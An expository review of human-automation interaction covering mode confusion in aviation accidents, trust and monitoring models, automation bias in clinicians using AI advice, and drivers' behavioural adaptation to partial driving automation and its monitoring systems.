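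Analysts also normally keep the written model the same throughout the search. A pilot who has once cancelled a capture by turning the wheel may never do it again, while another may learn the rule in training and forget it after five years without needing it. An analyst can check both versions, but the method doesn't predict when a pilot will move from one to the other. In this respect the written model is a fixed-human model, though it describes the pilot's beliefs in more detail than an error probability does. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the search with simulation, which can represent timing and the aircraft's motion better than a simple list of states. Someone still has to specify what the pilots believe, as with simulated reactor crews.

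### Air France 447

Sometimes the crew knows that the mode has changed but cannot tell what is happening. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

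The stall warning sounded for almost a minute, then stopped because the measured airspeed had fallen so low that the computers rejected the data used to trigger it. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the airspeed reading recovered and the warning came back, and it stopped again when the pilot pulled the nose up. French investigators concluded that the crew never formally identified the stall, and also cited the pilots' lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude.

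An alarm that normally signals a wrong action sounded when the pilot took the right one. A state machine that included the rule for switching off the warning could have revealed this reversal, but only if the analyst had thought to include airspeeds that low. As with MCAS, a test that presented one symptom at a time would not have revealed the problem.

### When an update changes the machine

The MD-88's autopilot follows the same rules on every flight, so a pilot's model of it can at least become accurate. Developers of a system that learns from data can change its rules overnight with an update that makes it better on average. Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100. Its user has learned to recognise the other 20 and handles them correctly herself, so together they get all 100 right. An update then raises the AI's total to 85, because it now gets 15 of the 20 difficult cases right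 but only 70 of the original 80. If the user carries on as before, she still does the 20 difficult cases by hand but accepts ten wrong answers among the rest, so together they get only 90 right.

Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, showed this effect in an experiment. People worked with a simulated AI and learned from feedback when to accept its recommendations. When the researchers replaced it with a more accurate version that made errors in new places, the team's performance fell. They measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old system's correct answers that the new one also gets right, which is 70/80, or 87.5%, in the example above. A developer can raise compatibility by penalising new errors more heavily during training, usually with some loss of accuracy. The simulated AI's errors followed a simple pattern that users could learn in one sitting.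 When errors follow no learnable pattern, an update disrupts less of what the user has learned, but the user also had less reason to rely on the old version.

A language model can change while its name stays the same. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked two versions of GPT-4, released three months apart, whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. A change in the model's tendency to answer yes or no could explain much of the drop, so the result does not prove that the model had become worse at mathematics. The cause would have made little difference to a user who relied on the answers.

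Chatbots can also change mode without a command from the user. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing between a fast model and a slower one that reasons for longer. The switching mechanism failed for part of the first day, and users got noticeably worse answers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged the fault the next day and promised to show more clearly which model was answering. Users had faced the three conditions that Woods and Sarter describe: a change they had not commanded, a poor understanding of how the system chose, and little sign of what it had chosen.

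A model checker could search the switching rules if the developer wrote them down, but not the language model itself, which has no short list of modes to compare with the user's expectations. Companies that build on a model can often reduce the problem by staying on a dated version and testing its replacement before they switch, but only until the developer retires the old version. People who use a chatbot through its app may not have that choice.

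## Trust, monitoring and overreliance

A driver whose car has parked itself safely a hundred times probably watches it less closely than on the first day. An analyst using STPA can record this drop in attention as a scenario but cannot predict when it will happen. Psychologists have studied it by measuring how much people trust a machine, how often they check it and how many of its failures they catch.

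### How trust follows experience

In 1992, Lee and Moray published an experiment in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe the procedure in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump was reliable and dropped sharply after each fault.

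Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give its coefficients, which multiply out to:

T(t) = 0.570·T(t−1) + 0.062·P(t) − 0.013·P(t−1) − 0.740·F(t) + 0.296·F(t−1)

T(t) is trust on trial t, from 1 to 10. P is the system's performance as a percentage of the best possible. F is a code for the size of the fault, from 0 for none to 4 for a pump that is off by 35%. Suppose the plant has been running at 80%, and a 30% pump fault (code 3) cuts its performance to 60% for one trial:

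| Trial | Trust |
|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 |
| During the fault | 5.7 |
| One trial later | 8.3 |
| Two trials later | 8.6 |
| Three trials later | 8.8 |

Adding trials further back did not improve the fit. Older experience still affects trust through the previous trial's trust, but its weight shrinks by 43% with every trial, leaving only 6% after five. According to this equation, an operator who has had a thousand good trials trusts the plant no more than one who has had twenty. The equation therefore cannot represent how years of uneventful flying affect a pilot's trust.

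The ratings may also exaggerate the link between trust and performance. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) points out that the instructions told participants to assess the plant's performance when they rated their trust. Raeth and Reising adapted the equation for combat pilots by adding danger and a longer memory, but they concede that no experimental data support their extended scale of faults.

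Yang and colleagues studied how single successes and failures of an aid affect trust. Their 75 participants tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. On each of 40 trials, participants answered alone, saw the aid's recommendation, answered again, learned whether they were right and rated their trust. The aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did. A failure reduced trust more if the participant's final answer was also wrong, and a success raised it more if the participant's first answer had been wrong. Lee and Moray's equation gives equal weight to a rise in performance and a fall of the same size. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes switching between several linear equations so that good and bad performance can have different effects.

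### Trust and self-confidence

An operator who distrusts a pump's controller may still use it if she thinks she would do worse by hand. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), tested this with a simulated plant. A model combining trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the plant's three automatic controllers. Operators also checked automation more often when they did not trust it.

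Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, describe how an operator might decide between automatic and manual control. She forms beliefs about the automation's capability and her own. At each step, her trust moves part of the way towards her belief about the automation, and her self-confidence does the same towards her belief about herself. Her preference for automatic or manual control builds up gradually, and she switches only when it passes a threshold. Her trust can therefore decline for some time with no visible effect before she suddenly switches to manual control.

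What an operator can learn about automation depends on what she can observe. An air traffic controller can see how well a radar is working even when she isn't relying on it, but an office worker can only judge a photocopier's automatic sorter by using it. If an operator turns off automation that she can only judge by using, she gets no new evidence about it. In Gao and Lee's model, her belief then drifts back towards her original expectation. If that expectation was low, she may never try the automation again, even after an engineer has fixed it. The model can treat manual skill in the same way, since a pilot who always uses the autopilot gets no evidence about how well she still flies by hand.

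### Calibration

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argue that trust should match what the automation can do, which they call calibration. People who trust automation too much tend to misuse it by relying on it where it fails, while those who trust it too little tend to leave useful automation switched off.

A person's trust in an aid can match its average accuracy without matching its accuracy on any particular type of case. Suppose an aid reads 95% of adults' scans correctly but only 60% of children's, and a radiologist sees six adults for every child. The aid is right 90% of the time overall. If she treats every reading as 90% likely to be correct, she trusts the aid slightly too little with adults and far too much with children. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how well a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

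Clinicians can trust AI too much or too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found overreliance or a related bias in 10 of them. It also describes studies in which clinicians lost trust in the AI after seeing it make errors, even though it was performing within its expected range.

People's stated trust is an unreliable guide to their behaviour. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study, mostly of nurses, in which participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The paper contrasts this result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI and mostly kept to their own judgement. The two results do not contradict each other, because the tasks and professions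 differed.

### How many failures an ideal checker would miss

People have good reason to check a machine less as it improves, since most checks find nothing. To say that someone checks too little, an analyst needs to know how much checking would be right. Signal detection theory, which describes how to tell signals from noise, gives a way to calculate the right amount.

The checker gets an impression of how suspicious each of the machine's outputs looks. Failures look more suspicious on average than correct outputs, but the two groups overlap. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is the checker's sensitivity, d′. She has to choose how suspicious an output must look before she raises an alarm.

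Let *p* be the share of outputs that are failures. An alarm is worth raising when the expected cost of staying silent is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm. That is true when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a failure as from a sound output, where

β = ((1 − *p*)/*p*) · (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Suppose d′ is 2 and a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. The machine then improves from one failure in 20 outputs to one in 1,000:

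| | 1 failure in 20 | 1 failure in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold β | 0.19 | 9.99 |
| Failures caught | 97% | 44% |
| Sound outputs flagged | 43% | 1.6% |
| Failures per 100,000 outputs | 5,000 | 100 |
| Failures missed per 100,000 outputs | 168 | 56 |

The checker now misses more than half of the failures even though she is making the best possible use of what she sees. If she kept the old threshold, she would catch about 53 more failures per 100,000 outputs but raise over 41,000 more false alarms. With a miss counted as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the extra false alarms would outweigh the extra catches. The system is still safer overall, but misses have fallen only threefold while failures have fallen fiftyfold.

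Bainbridge argued that an operator's chance of missing a failure depends on how often the machine fails, but gave no figure. For this ideal checker, the chance of missing a failure rises from 3% to 56% when the machine improves. An analyst who still assumed 3% would expect about three misses per 100,000 outputs from the improved machine, when the true number is 56.

Experiments with human searchers show a similar pattern. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in simulated baggage images. The searchers missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained a target, and about 30% when one in a hundred did.

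Checking less because failures are rare is rational inattention, and it becomes complacency only when someone checks less than the failure rate and the stakes warrant. In the example, a checker who catches 44% of the improved machine's failures is not complacent, but one with the same sensitivity who catches 20% might be. The right standard depends on the stakes, so if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the ideal checker catches 84%. If an operator's employer penalises her for delays and she is unlikely to suffer from a miss, her threshold may be sensible for her but much too high for the passengers.

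The formula treats her sensitivity as fixed, but a person who only glances at an output gathers less evidence. If d′ fell from 2 to 1, the ideal checker would catch only about 4% of the improved machine's failures, because she would be so poor at telling them apart from sound outputs that raising an alarm would rarely be worthwhile.

### What real checkers miss

In the best-known experiment on complacency, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had students do a simplified flight simulation. The students steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. The system corrected a constant 87.5% or 56% of faults for some students, and alternated between these rates every ten minutes for others. Students with a constant rate caught about a third of the faults the system missed, while those with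 an alternating rate caught about four-fifths.

Rarity alone probably does not explain such a large gap, because the automation in the constant groups failed about as often, on average, as in the variable groups. The failures were not hard to see either, since students who had only the gauges to watch detected them very well. Students in the constant groups apparently stopped looking because they had other things to do and the automation seemed predictable. Parasuraman and Manzey later attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people allocate attention, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts.

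Automation bias takes two forms. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, and a commission error is following the aid's wrong advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both in students using a simulated cockpit. Students with an aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without one missed about 3% of those events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time. They knew that the other instruments were always accurate, and could have avoided these errors by checking those instruments and acting on the readings.

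Professional training does not eliminate overreliance. In a 1998 study of 25 airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, the omission rate was about 55%, and all the pilots who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down. Several later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there. Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, give similar figures but credit them to Skitka and colleagues' work on highly reliable aids in general, without mentioning the lower rates in the student experiment. Incentives also seem to matter, since students in a follow-up made fewer errors if they expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

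A person may also notice that the automation has failed but be poorly prepared to take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested this with a navigation task, which people did by hand or with an expert system at one of four levels of automation, from offering advice to making the decision. When the system failed, people who had been using full automation took longer to decide on their own. They had perceived the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what they meant. The loss was smaller at the intermediate levels, which kept people involved in the decision. Endsley and Kiris attributed it mainly to the change from actively working something out to passively watching.

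In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments to see how the degree of automation affects performance and situation awareness. The degree is higher when the machine does more of the work, and when its work extends from gathering information to acting on it. More automation improved performance while it worked, but when it failed, people with more automation did worse and were less aware of the situation. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The losses after a failure were most likely when the machine chose what to do as well as analysing information.

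### Is complacency a cause or a label?

Dekker and Hollnagel objected in 2004 that complacency explains nothing. If investigators decide that a pilot missed a mode change because she was complacent, and their only evidence of complacency is that she missed it, they have renamed the event. Such an explanation is also impossible to disprove. They criticised "loss of situation awareness" on similar grounds.

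This objection is serious for accident reports that stop at "the crew became complacent", but weaker against an experiment that measures monitoring separately from its outcome. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure trust, awareness and workload and use them to predict performance. For example, an experimenter can record how often operators look at a gauge before anything goes wrong, then test whether those who looked less often miss more failures.

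Moray and Inagaki pointed out that even an ideal observer can miss failures, because no one can look everywhere at once. They argued that researchers should call an operator complacent only if she looks at an instrument less often than an optimal strategy requires. Most of the early experiments did not calculate this strategy, so their low detection rates show that people miss many failures but not how much of this is due to complacency.

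Jamieson and Skraaning tested the lumberjack effect in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator and did not find the expected trade-off between better routine performance and worse performance after a failure. Licensed operators have years of training, work in crews and know their plant, while most participants in the 18 experiments were doing simpler tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers of complex systems should not rely on the effect.

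Wickens, Onnasch, Sebok and Manzey replied that the study was not a proper test because it did not measure routine performance, which is half of the trade-off, and may have had too few participants to detect an effect. They also questioned the kind of automation it used and its measure of awareness, and noted that the operators' own ratings gave the lumberjack effect some support. These are good reasons not to treat the result as a refutation. But the effect still has not been clearly demonstrated in this setting, so a nuclear regulator has little basis for using a figure from the laboratory.

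### When clinicians get wrong advice

AI advice on diagnosis has given researchers a convenient way to study automation bias in professionals, because they can plant errors and count who follows them. One of the largest effects comes from an experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong:

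| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced got more than half of these cases wrong. Ten correct suggestions were apparently enough for the radiologists to find the system credible.

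Doctors can ask language models about anything and get fluent advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a randomised trial to test whether training protects doctors from the models' errors. All 44 physicians, recruited in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

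*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if the harm was confined to those cases, it averaged about 28 points per case. But the trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

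The same risk exists outside medicine. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem chosen so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of those working without AI solved it, compared with 60% to 70% of those using GPT-4.

Other studies found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which adopting a wrong AI answer harmed pathologists' performance in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%.

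That 0.2% is low mainly because the AI was seldom wrong. It displayed an incorrect prediction 120 times, and about one in ten of those misled the pathologists. The AI in the mammogram experiment was wrong in 30% of cases after the first ten, far more often than a useful product would be. A safety case needs to include both how often the AI is wrong and how often people follow it when it is. An experiment with planted errors can measure only the second, and that rate may be different when errors are rare.

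### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people anchor on the machine's advice, designers could ask them to commit to an answer before seeing it. In earlier work on radiology, readers who first recorded a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether the AI was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, deciding first seems to have raised their threshold for accepting advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

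*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared seeing the AI's analysis before and after giving one's own answer, among 70 clinicians using a version of GPT-4 set up for the trial. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first, and 82% when they gave their own answer first and then saw the analysis. The difference between the last two scores was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to detect a gap of 10 points and could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first. The researchers did not plant any errors in the AI's analysis, so the trial is better evidence of the benefits of good advice than of protection from bad advice.

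It also showed that clinicians' answers sometimes influenced the AI, despite instructions to ignore them. Clinicians who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's own list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. A second opinion influenced by the first is less useful as a check. Designers could avoid this by withholding the clinician's answer until the AI has produced its own.

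People can still abandon an answer they have committed to after seeing an AI's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong.

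Physicians resisted bad advice more often when they judged that none of its citations supported it. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, so other features of those questions may have made the AI's wrong answers more convincing. Still, sources meant to help a doctor check an answer can evidently accompany a wrong one and make it look sound.

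*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify.

A different remedy is to tell people which answers deserve scrutiny. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which had planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

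This could help people distinguish good advice from bad, which deciding first did not seem to do. But the researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so the other models had no particular reason to share them. Language models learn from much of the same text and may make some of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, as it is when two reactor operators share a theory about the plant. A green light on a shared error could make a physician less likely to question it.

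These trials also don't show how long a remedy lasts. Everett's clinicians used the system for an hour, and Qazi's for 75 minutes. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) gives recommendations for experiments that follow people through repeated use. A clinician who must enter a diagnosis before she can see the AI's may think hard about it in the first week, but after a year in which the AI has nearly always been right, she may enter anything just to reach the next screen.

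## How people change their behaviour once a system is in use

A clinician who enters any diagnosis just to see the AI's answer uses the system in a way its designers did not intend. Researchers call such unintended changes in behaviour behavioural adaptation. The term includes complacency, but people can also adapt while paying full attention. A driver with better brakes, for example, may watch the road as carefully as before but drive faster.

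### Spending a safety gain

Engineers usually estimate the benefit of a safety feature by assuming that people will behave as they did before. A simple formula allows for adaptation:

net benefit = engineered benefit × (1 − share offset)

The share offset is the fraction of the safety gain that people use up on speed, comfort or other tasks. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, uses an equivalent formula and describes an experiment that shows how it works. Drivers in a stationary car decided how late they could cross in front of an approaching one. On some trials, the experimenters restricted the stationary car's acceleration. Full acceleration added 0.50 seconds to the safety margin, but drivers who had it accepted gaps that were 0.37 seconds shorter. They gave up 0.37/0.50, or 74%, of the gain:

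net benefit = 0.50 × (1 − 0.74) = 0.13 seconds

The drivers were still safer with full acceleration, but only by about a quarter of what an engineer would have predicted. If the share offset is 1, no benefit remains, and if it is more than 1, the feature does harm. Painted pedestrian crossings seem to be an example of harm. In a five-year study of 400 painted and 400 unpainted crossings, drivers hit about twice as many pedestrians on the painted ones, relative to the number of people crossing. Evans thinks the paint made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful.

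People also adapt to changes that look dangerous. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right, traffic deaths fell substantially, although officials had expected more accidents in the short term.

Evans found that drivers respond most to changes they can feel, such as better brakes or tyres. He found no measurable response to changes they cannot see, such as beams inside the doors, and little response to seat belts, which help only once a crash happens. For laws requiring seat belts, he estimates that changes in driver behaviour offset between −0.2 and 0.1 of the expected safety benefit, where a negative value means that people become more careful.

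### The Munich taxis and risk homeostasis

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so she can still steer and usually stops sooner. A 1986 study of German crash records predicted that fitting them to every car would prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes.

Biehl, Aschenbrenner and Wurm tested this on taxi drivers in Munich. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports that they assigned drivers at random to taxis with or without anti-lock brakes and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. Without random assignment, riskier drivers might have chosen the better brakes, making the brakes look less effective.

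Taxis with anti-lock brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, with no overall change. Their drivers seemed to take less care on snow and ice than the better brakes justified. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer. However, the extra crashes were less severe than those the brakes prevented, so Evans concludes that the brakes still reduced harm, though by less than expected.

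The Munich researchers were testing a prediction of risk homeostasis theory, proposed by the psychologist Gerald Wilde. The theory holds that drivers have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to return to it. In this theory, better brakes do not change that target, so drivers should offset the whole safety benefit in the long run (a share offset of 1). The total number of crashes in Munich is consistent with this prediction, but also with a benefit too small for the study to detect.

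Evans thinks crash data refute the theory. Americans were about ten times as likely to die per mile travelled in 1921 as in 1988, and death rates also differ greatly between types of road. Such large differences should not exist if drivers kept their actual risk constant. Evans accepts that drivers might have felt equally safe in both eras, but a theory about feelings alone would not predict how many people crash. He is a hostile critic who compares the theory's supporters to believers in a flat earth, but the offsets he documents vary so widely that they are hard to reconcile with a rule that the offset is always complete.

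Later research on anti-lock brakes shows how hard it is to identify adaptation from crash rates. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, began a research programme after studies found that an apparent rise in single-vehicle crashes almost cancelled out the brakes' benefit. In another project, NHTSA lent drivers six instrumented cars, with and without anti-lock brakes, for two months. It found no significant difference in speed, following distance or overtaking. In a British survey, TRL, a transport research laboratory, found more accidents among older men and women whose cars had anti-lock brakes. One explanation TRL considers is that younger men have the strength to use the brakes better, which has nothing to do with taking risks.

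### A month with partial automation

In partial driving automation (Level 2), the system steers and controls the car's speed while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. Evans's findings suggest that drivers will adapt to the system because they can feel it working all the time. It also makes it easier for them to take their hands off the wheel and their eyes off the road, which could offset any safety gain.

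*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes two studies that followed drivers for a month. IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is an American research body funded by insurers. In one study, 29 people drove a Volvo whose system required them to keep their hands on the wheel. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the automation on than when driving unaided.

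The Volvo drivers were in three groups, partly because the car received software updates during the research. Two groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start, and this hardly changed. Drivers may choose to switch the automation on when the road is easy or when they want to do something else. That could explain part of the difference from unaided driving, but it less easily explains why two groups became more distracted over time.

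The other study followed 14 people with no previous experience of partial automation as they drove a Tesla with Autopilot. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers' attention only by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it sensed none, it gave a reminder, then stronger warnings, and finally stopped the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

In just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Only 72 went beyond the initial reminder. Sixteen led to a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver. Between the first week and the fourth, reminders per mile rose by 26%, but warnings that escalated fell by 64%.

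Around the time of each reminder, drivers were looking away, taking both hands off the wheel and doing other things more often than before. They had learned how quickly they had to nudge the wheel, and took their hands off again sooner afterwards. A manufacturer that counted only the escalated warnings might conclude that drivers had become more attentive. With only 14 drivers, the percentages are uncertain, but the study shows how a driver can meet the monitoring system's requirements without watching the road.

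### What a camera can miss

Many newer cars use a camera to check where the driver is looking, which is more direct than sensing force on the wheel. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in which drivers were using a system with this kind of monitoring. Each was driving a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways.

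In San Antonio in February 2024, a driver following directions to a charging station hit a stationary car at about 75 mph and killed its driver. In the five seconds before the crash, the surviving driver's gaze alternated between his car's central screen (1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds) and the road (0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds). The monitoring system rated him as attentive. It issued an alert only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and each glance at the road restarted the count.

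Under that rule, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.5 seconds and back for half a second without ever getting an alert. She would be looking away 90% of the time, and at 70 mph she would travel about 140 metres during each look away. The San Antonio driver did get two alerts in the last 30 seconds, but he still looked away for 14 to 20 seconds of that time.

Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, has stricter requirements for its top ratings:

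| Behaviour | The Ford system | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Counted, including 10 seconds in total within 30 |
| Looking back at the road | A brief glance restarts the count | Only a 2-second look restarts it |
| Holding a phone high on the steering wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

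The other crash happened in Philadelphia a week later. A driver impaired by alcohol was travelling at about 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit when she hit a stopped car and pushed it into another, killing the drivers of both cars. The camera system recorded her as looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds. An image from two seconds before the crash showed her holding a rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another driver in the same position and had him look at a phone there, the system recorded him as looking at the windscreen.

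The NTSB could not establish exactly what the Philadelphia driver was looking at, but its test shows that she could have used her phone without triggering an alert. In both crashes, the driver was the main safeguard against the hazard. Ford said it would not expect its automatic braking to react to a stationary vehicle at highway speed in such conditions. Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow down, at speeds above 65 mph, for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this limit.

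Better monitoring might have helped, and the NTSB recommends that NHTSA require it. The European Union already requires a distraction warning system in new cars, but the United States has no comparable standard. Designers can also give the driver more to do. Research that the NTSB cites found that drivers stay more engaged when they share the steering with the automation, although the car then stays less precisely centred in its lane. Better automation made drivers less attentive, as it did Bainbridge's operators. In another study, drivers did considerably more unrelated tasks with newer systems, which steered for longer without interruption, than with the same maker's older ones.

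### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Early insurance data on Nissan's partial automation system, ProPILOT Assist, were encouraging. HLDI (2019), the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported early evidence that the system was preventing crashes. Later research did not support this conclusion. IIHS (2024) describes a study in which Jessica Cicchino compared police-reported crash rates in 17 US states for cars with different equipment. These are the results for crashes in which one Nissan Rogue or another vehicle ran into the back of the other:

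| Equipment on the Rogue | Crash rate compared with no crash avoidance features |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and automatic braking | 49% lower |
| The same, with adaptive cruise control | 54% lower |
| ProPILOT Assist | 62% lower |

ProPILOT Assist seems to add some safety benefit, but the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use it. The differences in crash rates were also greatest in the dark, and cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights. In BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on crashes in which a car left its lane.

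None of these data show whether the automation was on when a car crashed. Suppose a system prevented 20% of crashes while in use, but drivers used it for only a tenth of their driving. If the risk were otherwise the same, total crashes would fall by 2%, which is hard to detect. A 20% increase in risk while the system was in use would be equally hard to detect. Cicchino looked at highways separately, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The cars were also at least five years old, so newer systems may perform differently.

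Crash rates show only the net benefit in the formula. If that is close to zero, the automation may have had little engineered benefit, or drivers may have offset a real benefit by paying less attention. The month-long studies make distraction a plausible explanation, but they did not measure its effect on crashes.

### Tesla investigations in 2025 and 2026

NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system that requires the driver's full attention despite its name. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that the inquiry opened in October 2025 and covers 2.9 million cars. It followed dozens of reports of cars running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. According to regulators, many drivers involved in accidents said the car gave no warning before behaving erratically.

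In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation of more than 3.2 million Teslas. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that regulators have evidence of crashes in which the system did not warn drivers in time that its cameras could not see well enough. A late warning is especially dangerous for a driver who has come to rely on warnings to know when to look up.

These investigations are still open, and NHTSA has not concluded from them that the cars are defective. The public record of individual crashes is also limited. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) drew on partly redacted federal filings. Even with complete records, the fact that the automation was on would not establish whether it caused the crash or what the driver was doing.

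### When a whole organisation drifts

Organisations can adapt in the same way as individual drivers. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen describes work as moving within three boundaries. The business loses too much money to survive beyond the first, the staff have too much work beyond the second, and an accident can happen beyond the third.

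Managers try to cut costs and workers try to save effort, so both tend to push the work towards the boundary of safe operation. They notice straight away when a shortcut saves time or money, but they usually cannot see how much safety margin it uses up. Backup safeguards make the loss of margin harder to see, because one can fail without any visible effect. Several departments may each give up a little margin without knowing that the others are doing the same.

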